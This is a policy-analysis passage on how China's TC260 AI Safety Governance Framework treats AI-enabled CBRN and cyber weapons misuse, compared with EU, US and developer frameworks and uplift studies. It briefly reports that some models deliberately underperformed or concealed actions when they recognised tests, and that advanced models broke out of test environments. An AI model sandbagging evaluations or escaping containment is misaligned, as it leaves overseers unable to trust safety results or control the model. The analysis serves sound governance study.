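# Misuse of dual-use items and technologies in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

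## What is the framework, and what did it say about dual-use misuse in 2024?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese policy document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends safeguards against them. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee that works under China's internet regulator, published version 1.0, *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. Version 1.0 lists "misuse of dual-use items and technologies" as a risk, warning that AI could help people without specialist training to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that it could help to design cyber weapons.

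Dual-use items are goods, software, technology and knowledge that have both civilian and military or weapons uses. A machine tool that cuts car parts may also cut missile parts. Western governments and AI companies usually group the weapons in question as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Discussions of AI and CBRN weapons focus on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with what they could do without it, for example with a search engine. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the same comparison when it asks how experts would evaluate biological risk "with and without AI tools".

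### TC260 and the status of the framework

TC260 dates from 15 April 2002, according to *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*, an entry under the committee's earlier name in the cyber policy database of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The Standardization Administration of China formed it, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). According to SESEC (2024), a report from a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards organisations, three bodies now direct the committee's work: the Standardization Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI.

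TC260 is also tied to the CAC through Wang Jingtao, who chaired TC260 in December 2024 while serving as a vice-administrator of the CAC. The agenda in SESEC (2026) shows Wang still in both posts at the end of March 2026. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, go further. They describe TC260 as an organisation under the CAC and credit the CAC with guiding the whole framework project.

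The framework is not law, so a developer breaks no rule merely by ignoring it. TC260 spoke of "essential technical guidance" in a statement published by China Daily (2024). The compliance publisher DataGuidance, in *China*, described version 1.0 as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard, and the lawyer Liza Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, called it "non-binding yet helpful guidance".

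The document still matters. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 issued a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and standards on labelling AI-generated content have since come into force. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

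### One risk among 26

TC260 divided the risks in version 1.0 into two families. Inherent risks come from the technology itself: from models and algorithms (opaque reasoning, for instance), from data (poisoned training data) and from AI systems (a disrupted supply of chips). Application risks come from how people use the technology, and here the drafters made four groups:

- cyberspace risks, with five entries, such as false content and cyberattacks;
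- real-world risks, with three;
- cognitive risks, with two, one of them "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their existing tastes;
- ethical risks, with three, including AI that escapes human control.

A table at the end of the document names 26 risks, 13 in each family. Misuse of dual-use items is the last of the three real-world risks. The other two are accidents and failures in sectors such as finance, energy and traffic, and the use of AI in crime, including terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs.

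Version 1.0 does not rank the risk of nuclear weapons misuse above or below other risks, such as information cocoons. As the law firm DLA Piper observed in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), TC260 classified risks by type, not by severity, whereas the European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

### The wording of the entry

The entry, numbered 3.2.2(c), is a single sentence about how "improper use or abuse" of AI could threaten national, economic and public health security. It gives two examples. The first concerns nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, which TC260 fears that people without expertise could "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" because AI is "greatly reducing the capability requirements". The second is the design of cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities and can strike a wide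 range of targets.

The four verbs (design, synthesize, acquire and use) cover the steps from first idea to attack. Designing a weapon mostly takes knowledge, while synthesising an agent takes laboratory skill. Acquiring means getting hold of a weapon or its ingredients without making them, and using covers what happens afterwards. "Synthesize" suits chemistry and biology much better than missiles. "Capability" in this sentence means the human skill a would-be attacker needs. TC260 is concerned here with amateurs who become competent. The example does not cover state programmes or trained weapons scientists who work faster with AI.

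Much of the sentence in entry 3.2.2(c) has an American precedent. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Its first example was lowering the barrier for non-experts "to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons, and its second was offensive cyber operations through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Entry 3.2.2(c) repeated these elements in the same order less than a year later. TC260 cited no source, but the similarity is probably not a coincidence. The wording has outlasted the American order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code at Counsel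 Stack.

Version 1.0 covers cyber threats twice. In 3.2.1(d), on cyberattacks, TC260 listed vulnerability exploitation, password cracking, malicious code, phishing and other techniques, and noted that AI lowers the threshold for all of them. It then included cyber weapons among the dual-use risks in 3.2.2(c). The simpler explanation is that TC260 adopted the cyber example along with the rest of the American definition, although the repetition could be defended on grounds of scale, since 3.2.2(c) concerns weapons that hit many targets and 3.2.1(d) also covers everyday hacking.

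The framework drops radiological weapons from the list and adds missiles. This change probably reflects Chinese export-control law, which restricts the sale and transfer of sensitive goods and know-how to foreigners. When version 1.0 appeared, China had separate export rules for nuclear, missile, biological and chemical items, the same four categories that the framework lists. The State Council had issued the missile rules, the *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies*, in 2002. Three weeks after TC260 published the framework, the State Council issued its *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which replaced all four sets of rules from 1 December. TC260 gave no reason for omitting radiological weapons, but the entry offers its weapons as examples ("such as"), so the omission hardly amounts to a decision that radiological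 weapons do not matter.

### "Dual-use items" as a legal term

The entry's heading comes from the same body of law. The same phrase appears in the title of China's licensing list for traders, the *Catalogue of import and export licenses for dual-use items and technologies* (2021). China's legislature, the National People's Congress, defined dual-use items in its *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) as goods, technologies and services with civil uses that may also serve military purposes or add to military potential, especially those that help someone "to design, develop, produce or use" weapons of mass destruction or the "means of delivery" for them. The State Council's 2024 definition is nearly the same. "Means of delivery" explains why the entry mentions missiles. But the entry's verbs "synthesize" and "acquire" are not among the four in the law, which is one more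 sign that TC260 took the body of the entry from elsewhere.

As a result, the heading and text do not quite match. The heading suggests a passage about people diverting sensitive chemicals or laboratory equipment to weapons, but the text is about AI reducing the skill that weapons require. One way to reconcile them is to treat the AI system as the dual-use technology that people misuse, though CFG's policy brief *Double-edged tech* found no multilateral consensus on whether advanced AI counts as dual-use. Another is to treat AI as a way to obtain dual-use knowledge. Chinese law is compatible with this reading, because controlled items include "technical materials and other data" about the goods themselves, and a model that can supply such material on request serves some of the same purposes as a controlled document. TC260 did not choose between the two readings in 2024, though its 2025 revision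 leans towards the second.

### The safeguards

Five passages in different parts of version 1.0 relate to the weapons risk, but the closing table matches only some of them to that risk.

| Passage | What TC260 asks for | Where the closing table files it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.2(a) | Limit services to the user's actual situation and cut features open to abuse | Dual-use misuse; illegal and criminal activities |
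| 4.2.2(b) | Trace the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction | All three real-world risks |
| 4.1.2(c) | Keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training data | Improper content and poisoning in training data; data leakage |
| 4.1.2(f) | Obey export controls when providing models and algorithms abroad | Improper content and poisoning in training data |
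| 5.1 | Grade AI systems, manage their end use, and register those above a threshold | All 13 application risks together |

Service limits, the first of these, make sense for a narrow product. A bank's customer-service assistant does not need to discuss pathogens, so its operator can block the subject with little loss. The rule that a system should not go beyond its "preset scope" is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, whose scope includes most of chemistry and biology because students and researchers want help with them.

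The idea of tracing end use comes from export control. Under China's 2020 export control law, an exporter must submit a certificate from the end user or that user's government showing who will use the item and for what. The end user promises not to change the use or pass the item on without consent. The State Council added more detailed rules in 2024. An exporter who discovers that the use may have changed must stop exporting and report it, and must keep the paperwork for at least five years. The commerce ministry may verify the end use and add importers or end users who don't cooperate to a watchlist.

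Most of this has no obvious counterpart in an AI service, where there are no shipments or licence applications and users don't file certificates stating their intentions. A provider can try to infer a user's purpose from conversations and accounts, but it cannot do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. TC260 asked developers to "improve the ability to trace" end use without specifying what records to keep, for how long, or whom to tell.

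Excluding sensitive data from training is the most concrete of the five safeguards, and it acts earliest. AI companies commonly train finished models to refuse dangerous requests, but Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security pointed out in his 2023 annotation of the American order that others can easily train those refusals away. They can't recover material that the model never learned. How well the exclusion works depends on what counts as "sensitive data", which TC260 did not define. A narrow definition would leave in the ordinary science that weapons work draws on, while a broad one would remove much of what makes a model useful to a chemist.

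The closing table connects this measure with data problems and leaves it out of the dual-use row. That omission may not mean much, because some of the table's other pairings are clearly loose. The table lists export-control compliance as a remedy for poisoned training data, and its only technical measure against accidents in traffic and energy is tracing the end use of weapons-related systems. It also lists the same two technical measures against nuclear misuse as against gambling and drug crime. The safest inference is that TC260 had not yet thought of the weapons risk as one problem with its own remedies.

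The countermeasures cover the cyber half of the entry less well. TC260 named only nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields in the training-data rule, and only the same four kinds of weapon in the end-use rule. For the separate cyberattack entry, the table lists a mechanism that stops outsiders from tampering with a model, which does little to protect the people whom the model's user attacks.

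Export-control compliance also has a limited reach. The 2020 law governs transfers out of China and provision to foreigners, so it does not address a user in China who uses a Chinese model for weapons work. It could in principle tightly restrict services abroad, because even unlisted technology needs a licence if the exporter knows, or should know, that it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or terrorism.

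Concordia AI, in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* (2024), judged that the technical measures in version 1.0 "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks", meaning biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is slightly harsh on the weapons risk, since two of the measures explicitly name the weapons, but it is fair about the measures' limited depth.

### What the entry leaves out

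TC260 called the reduction in required skill "great" but gave no way to measure it. Measuring it would mean comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only ordinary tools, and version 1.0 contains no such test. TC260 said in its general guidelines that developers should run regular safety evaluations, but it did not ask them to test specifically whether their systems help with weapons.

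Version 1.0 also sets no capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. American and European developers and regulators had begun to write such thresholds by then. The closest provision is the proposal in section 5.1 to register systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach "a certain threshold". That threshold would measure general capability, which is at best a rough guide to how much a model knows about pathogens, and TC260 gave no figure for it. DLA Piper read the passage as a plan for official assessment and approval before a system reaches the market, with the thresholds to be set later. The text mentions only registration and a duty to maintain protection throughout the system's life.

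TC260 was just as vague about who is responsible. It addressed the technical measures to developers, service providers and users collectively, and wrote the governance measures in the first person plural ("We should register AI systems") without naming an agency. The separate guidelines for service providers are more specific. Providers should report safety incidents to the "competent authorities" and reserve the right in their contracts to cut off customers who misuse the service. But these guidelines cover misuse of every kind, and TC260 did not specify who should act, or how quickly, when the misuse involves a weapon.

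## How did the 2025 and 2026 versions change this risk?

TC260 published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 with a rewritten weapons entry. The heading no longer mentions dual-use items and now reads "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", in the English that Sheehan and Singer quote. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, and its clearest changes concern cyber weapons, open-weight models and AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own.

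### The reasoning in version 2.0

In 2024, TC260 said that AI reduces the skill needed to make weapons, but did not explain how. It added an explanation in 2025, and Jiang (2025) quoted it at some length in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.

According to the framework, developers often train models on very broad collections of text, which may include foundational knowledge related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents to use in its answer, so it can draw on text that was not in its training data. Without effective governance, extremists or terrorists could use such systems to obtain know-how and "even to design, manufacture, synthesize and use" these weapons. That would undermine existing control regimes and increase the danger to peace and security in every region.

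Retrieval is the most useful addition because it exposes a gap in training-data exclusion. Even if a developer removes every sensitive document from the training data, the finished model can still retrieve one while answering a user's question. Closing the gap means controlling which sources the system can search or what it will do with them. The added risk depends on the source. A patient person could usually find the same page on the open web, so the system helps by finding it faster and explaining it. A system connected to a private document collection could reveal things that an outsider would not find at all.

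The argument is weakest where it moves from know-how to weapons. Someone who understands how a weapon works still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, but TC260 makes this step with the word "even" and does not discuss those requirements. The heading mentions "capabilities" as well as knowledge, yet TC260 explains only how knowledge spreads.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
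|---|---|---|
| Heading | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | Loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities |
| Place in the taxonomy | Application risks, real-world group | Application risks |
| Weapons named | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile, cyber | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile |
| Who misuses AI | Non-experts | Extremists and terrorists |
| Route to harm | AI reduces the skill required | Training data contains weapons knowledge, and retrieval can bring in more |
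| What is at stake | National, economic and public health security | Control regimes, world and regional peace |
| Safeguards | Limits on services, tracing of end use | Exclusion of sensitive training data, among others |

TC260 defined the attacker by lack of skill in 2024 and by motive in 2025. The 2025 wording covers a trained chemist in a terrorist group, whom the 2024 wording left out, but it no longer covers an amateur acting out of curiosity. Skill is much easier to test for than motive, because researchers can recruit people without laboratory training but cannot recruit terrorists. Motive matters more to a provider deciding which accounts to block, but it is hard to infer from a conversation.

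Sheehan and Singer describe the new entry as dealing with CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. But the heading they quote still includes missiles and still omits radiological weapons, so TC260 kept its own grouping.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

In AI policy, "loss of control" usually refers to an AI system that people can no longer direct or stop. In the weapons entry, it refers to losing control over knowledge, which can happen even when the AI system does exactly what its user wants.

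The two problems need different remedies. Sheehan and Singer report that in version 2.0, TC260 recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for runaway systems in extreme situations. An operator could use such a switch to stop a chatbot from answering more questions about weapons, but it would not erase an answer that a user had already saved.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) classifies misuse and loss of control separately. Application risks arise when people misuse or abuse AI, or use it maliciously. Derivative risks include AI's escape from human control, as well as effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics. Under these definitions, a terrorist's consulting a model is an application risk, however serious the result.

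### How much was new in 2025?

TC260 added the derivative class of risks in version 2.0. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes the class to version 1.0 as well, but the 2024 version had only two families of risk, inherent and application. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* correctly describes the class as an addition. The confusion is understandable, because version 1.0 already mentioned disruption to employment and AI beyond human control, both in the ethical group of application risks. The new class made little difference to the weapons entry, which stayed where it was.

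TC260 asked for training-data exclusion in both version 1.0 and version 2.0, for the same four fields. Sheehan and Singer mention it as one of the countermeasures to catastrophic risks in their account of what changed in version 2.0. The change may be that version 2.0 pairs it with the weapons risk, which version 1.0's closing table did not do in 2024.

The vagueness of "sensitive" data also became a bigger problem in 2025, because TC260 now attributed the risk to "foundational knowledge", much of which is in ordinary textbooks.

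Sheehan and Singer call the entry perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training "inevitably incorporates dual-use knowledge". They seem right about the detail, but "inevitably" is their word. In the passage that China Daily reported, the training data "may include" such knowledge, and a demand to exclude it would be hard to reconcile with a belief that including it was inevitable.

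Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote one of the expert explainers that accompanied version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates and credited it with bringing existential risks "into policy considerations". Hong's examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Version 1.0 already included both, so Hong's point applies better to the weight and explanation TC260 gave these risks in version 2.0 than to their inclusion.

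The practical effect of these changes is less certain. Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change. But they think TC260 wrote the framework mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. If Sheehan and Singer are right about the audience, the weapons entry is more likely to reflect real concern than diplomacy.

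### Open-weight models

According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which TC260 calls "open-source". TC260 warned that defects in a base model can spread to the many products other developers build on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

TC260 did not connect malicious models specifically with weapons, but the connection is easy to make. The two measures it assigned to the weapons risk in 2024, service limits and end-use tracing, both depend on a provider to apply them. Excluding data from training still has an effect after a model is downloaded, but the new user can add documents through retrieval or further training.

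As a countermeasure, TC260 proposed strengthening the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it does seem to miss deliberate misuse. Assessing inherited flaws helps an honest developer who builds on a faulty model, but it does nothing about a criminal who wants the model to be harmful.

TC260 was more direct in version 3.0. Under the inherent risk "unreliable safety mechanisms", it stated that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of open-source models, and that developers cannot update or repair all copies at once. The second weakness matters a good deal for weapons because a company that finds its hosted chatbot giving dangerous help can correct the service that day, but it cannot recall model files that people have already downloaded.

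The same passage criticises closed models, whose makers design the safeguards centrally. Outsiders find the rules opaque and hard to audit, users cannot adjust them, and the safeguards distinguish poorly between situations. A closed model can therefore refuse a legitimate toxicologist's weapons-related question. TC260 thus identified different defects in open and closed models and did not recommend one over the other. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told China Daily (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026) that version 3.0 also calls for stronger management of open-source ecosystem safety.

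### Five levels of risk

Version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems but gave no scale for doing so. In version 2.0, TC260 added a scale of five risk levels, which SESEC lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and how widely it is used. Regulators are supposed to adapt the scale to their own sectors, and TC260 soon began work on a formal grading standard.

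The scheme suits systems with a definite job. Software that helps to run a power grid has a critical application, and a regulator for the energy sector can judge how many people a failure would affect. A general-purpose chatbot with a good knowledge of pathogens is much harder to place:

- **Application.** Most people use it for homework, emails and programming, which suggests a low or moderate level. Weapons work is also a possible application, and that would suggest the highest.
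- **Intelligence.** A leading model would score high, but a modest model trained on specialist biology could know more of what matters.
- **Scale.** A popular chatbot has a great many users, while a specialist model may have a few hundred. A weapons attack needs only one of them, so a small user base is weak evidence of safety.

The answer therefore depends on whether the grader considers typical use or the worst credible use. Grading by typical use would miss almost all of the weapons risk, while grading by worst use would put every capable general model at the top of the scale, so the levels would no longer help to decide which models need extra safeguards. A separate test of what the model can do in weapons-related fields would solve much of this problem, but dangerous capability is not one of the three factors.

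Open-weight models add another difficulty, because a developer publishing the parameters does not yet know what applications other people will use the model for, or at what scale. A model not tied to any sector also has no obvious sectoral regulator.

TC260 kept the three factors in version 3.0, where they appear among the opening principles, and devoted an appendix to grading. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), by the state broadcaster CNR, TC260 now puts more emphasis on matching safeguards to the level of risk. The initial grade therefore matters more, because a general model that is graded too low at the start would also receive safeguards that are too weak.

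### Cyber weapons and agents in version 3.0

The 2024 entry combined cyber weapons with nuclear, biological and chemical ones. In version 3.0, TC260 gave cyber threats their own group of three entries within the application risks. One entry, on the spread of attack capabilities, is close to the 2024 text on cyber weapons. In it, TC260 warns that AI greatly lowers the technical threshold for attacks, that attackers can give instructions in everyday language, and that they may even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. Another entry covers defences that fall behind. The third goes beyond the 2024 entry by covering agents that start an attack by themselves while pursuing a legitimate task. TC260 supported this third entry with a boxed note on tests in which advanced models completed multi-step attack simulations and broke out of their test environments.

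The preface to version 3.0 has a similar emphasis. In it, TC260 described the new dangers of the past year, including automated cyberattacks, the spread of digital risks into the physical world and the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can foresee. The preface does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In the opening principles, however, TC260 called for research on shared norms for "catastrophic risks" and for timely action against threats to human survival.

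Officials said little about those weapons when they released the new version. Xinhua's release announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions updated risk categories without naming any. On 15 September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that AI could help to make biological weapons. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) records that the spokesperson Guo Jiakun pointed to version 3.0, published the day before, and spoke generally about preventing misuse, but did not assess the risk of biological weapons.

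Biological risk had received official attention earlier that month. The 10 September issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was headed "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) attributed the recognition of both risks to the CAC's "latest governance framework", but linked to a news item dated 1 September, two weeks before version 3.0 came out. These accounts show that the regulator was concerned about biology, but they do not give the wording of a weapons entry in version 3.0, so they do not show whether TC260 kept, moved or revised its 2025 text.

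TC260 also added an appendix on managing the risks of agents, which is nine pages long in Chinese, three times the length of the appendix on grading. Agents could plausibly make the weapons risk worse because they can do more than retrieve documents for an answer. They can also search repeatedly, use other software and carry a plan through many stages. But the four agent risks in the main text are misused identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Most of these involve an agent failing its user or being hijacked by an outsider, and none describes a user deliberately using a working agent to pursue a weapon. An earlier TC260 report on agents also focused on "near-term operational risks" such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

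A passage on model behaviour in version 3.0 may matter more for weapons risks. TC260 reported that some models had deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done when they recognised a test. If a model did this in a test of biological or chemical knowledge, it could appear safer than it is, and a developer who relied on the result might release it with too few safeguards.

Version 3.0 is somewhat clearer than version 1.0 about who should act. CNR reports that government departments should now focus on rules, standards and monitoring, while companies must build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, described a system of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, told CNR that regular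 professional testing of safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed.

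## How does the Chinese treatment differ from Western treatments of CBRN uplift?

TC260 describes how AI could spread weapons knowledge and recommends safeguards. Western documents focus on how much a model helps someone who wants a weapon, and the leading American developers have set levels of help at which they add safeguards. Those levels are easier to test than anything in the Chinese text, but the developers also largely judge for themselves whether a model has reached them.

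### The European code and the American draft

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's public summary under the Code, describes the CBRN risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the harm they could do. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, uses almost identical words in a sample framework for developers, so both probably took them from the Code. The description covers experts as well as amateurs.

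Under the Code, developers define their own risk tiers. Signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. METR notes that such a framework must go "beyond best practice", so the standard should rise as the field improves.

The closest American document is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued this second public draft in January 2025. It quotes the definition from Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. TC260 had echoed the same definition a few months earlier.

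AI 800-1 recommends that developers manage marginal risk, meaning the misuse risk that a model adds to existing risk. It also covers the step from knowledge to a working weapon, which TC260 omits. It notes that attackers often need physical infrastructure and a means of distribution, and that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than the model does.

| | TC260's framework | EU Code | AI 800-1 | Developers' policies |
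|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile | CBRN | CBRN | Google: CBRN. Anthropic and OpenAI: mainly chemical and biological |
| Whose ability | Non-experts (2024), extremists and terrorists (2025) | Malicious actors of any skill | Malicious actors, especially non-experts | Novices first, then skilled teams |
| Trigger | No weapons-specific threshold | Systemic-risk status, then the developer's own tiers | Added misuse risk | Capability thresholds |
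| Evidence | General safety evaluations | Risk analysis and model evaluations | Measurement of added risk | Evaluations, expert testing, a written case for safety |
| Who acts | Developers, providers, users and government | The developer, under EU supervision | Mainly the original developer | The company |
| Legal force | Guidance | Voluntary code under a binding law | Voluntary draft | Company policy, partly backed by law |
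| Open-weight models | Warns that users can remove safeguards | No exemption for systemic-risk models | Gives hosting platforms a role | Google allows release if benefits outweigh risks |

### The developers' thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model reaches the first if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or acquire and then use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new weapon whose consequences might match or exceed those of COVID-19.

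OpenAI has three CBRN tiers. A model reaches the second when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice actors" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The third tier covers models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the full engineering work for a biological threat without human intervention.

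Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is less specific about the user. Its critical level applies to a model that "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures this uplift against a world without generative AI. In April 2026 it added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

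The companies specify what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach, bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. Google requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic plans to maintain filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass them, and protection against theft of the model.

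The companies also rank the weapons, which TC260 does not. OpenAI builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and prioritises biological testing because the potential harm is greater. A nuclear weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and OpenAI says nobody can fully study its development outside a classified setting. These obstacles are a good reason to worry less about an amateur using a chatbot to build a nuclear bomb. They matter less for a state programme, which may already have the material and staff.

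An article in TIME criticises the field for concentrating on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and giving much less attention to states and terrorist groups. It also argues that tests on pandemic viruses reveal little about chemical weapons or agents that do not spread between people. TC260's list is nominally broader, and its 2025 text names terrorists. But a developer would learn only that these dangers exist, because TC260 does not distinguish what a model could contribute to each.

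The Western thresholds are also imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 revision, objected that the biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. OpenAI's 2026 wording still gives no percentage, and Anthropic's "significantly" and Google's "severe scale" leave similar room for judgement.

### How researchers measure uplift

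An uplift study randomly divides people with similar skills into two groups. The control group gets ordinary resources, usually the internet without AI chatbots, and the other group gets AI as well. Both groups attempt the same tasks, which stand in for weapons work without producing anything dangerous. If 10 of 100 people succeed in the control group and 30 of 100 succeed with AI, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate.

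*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with biology tasks in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The 76 people in the control group could search the internet and watch videos. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants received no training in the techniques and had to find methods and choose materials themselves for five tasks that together model the production of a virus.

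The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

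Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results across tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggested that AI raises success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. AI users also got further before failing, and at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of them than of the other group succeeded. However, their chatbots often supplied wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

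Results were very different for computer-based work. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts with only the internet provided a comparison on four of the sets, and novices with AI outperformed them on three. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

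The two studies measured different stages of developing a weapon. TC260 wrote in 2024 that AI "greatly" reduces the skill needed to design, synthesise, acquire and use one. The computer study supports "greatly" for tasks close to design. The laboratory trial, which is closer to synthesis, does not support it for mid-2025 models, though a modest benefit is likely. Neither study examined acquisition or use. The trial's models are also well over a year old and their successors are much more capable, so its results are a poor guide to the present.

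In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models without waiting for conclusive trials, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank summary of the international report of the same name. OpenAI likewise reports that it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

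### One open-weight model under each scheme

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a large general-purpose model, and its own laboratory trial produced the figures in the earlier example. Thirty of 100 novices succeed with the model, compared with 10 without it. Anyone who downloads the model could remove its safeguards.

Under TC260's framework, the company should have excluded sensitive biological data before training and should grade the model. The trial result would not necessarily change the grade, because the grading factors do not include dangerous capability. Service limits and end-use tracing would have little effect once people had downloaded the model, and TC260 set no level of biological uplift at which a company should keep the weights private.

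In Europe, the first question is whether the model is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which depends partly on the computing power used to train it. If it is, open release does not exempt the company from the AI Act's safety duties. A company that had signed the Code would have to assess the biological risk, reduce it, and justify any remaining risk. The Code doesn't specify whether a rise from 10 to 30 successes is acceptable. According to BISI, the European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, so a regulator could now challenge the company's judgment.

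AI 800-1 recommends that the company measure the added risk and mitigate it before release. The platform hosting the download could set terms of use and report signs of misuse. All of this is voluntary, so a company could publish the weights without mitigating the risk.

The three developers' policies would come closest to stopping the release, if the company were one of the three:

- At Anthropic, the result would probably cross the first threshold. Its planned filters and access controls only work on a model that it hosts, so publishing the weights would defeat them. Its recommendation to the rest of the industry at this level mentions theft of weights but not deliberate publication.
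- OpenAI would probably place the model in tier 2 and would have to reduce the risk sufficiently before deployment. It tailors safeguards to how it releases a model, but does not specify what would be sufficient once strangers hold a copy.
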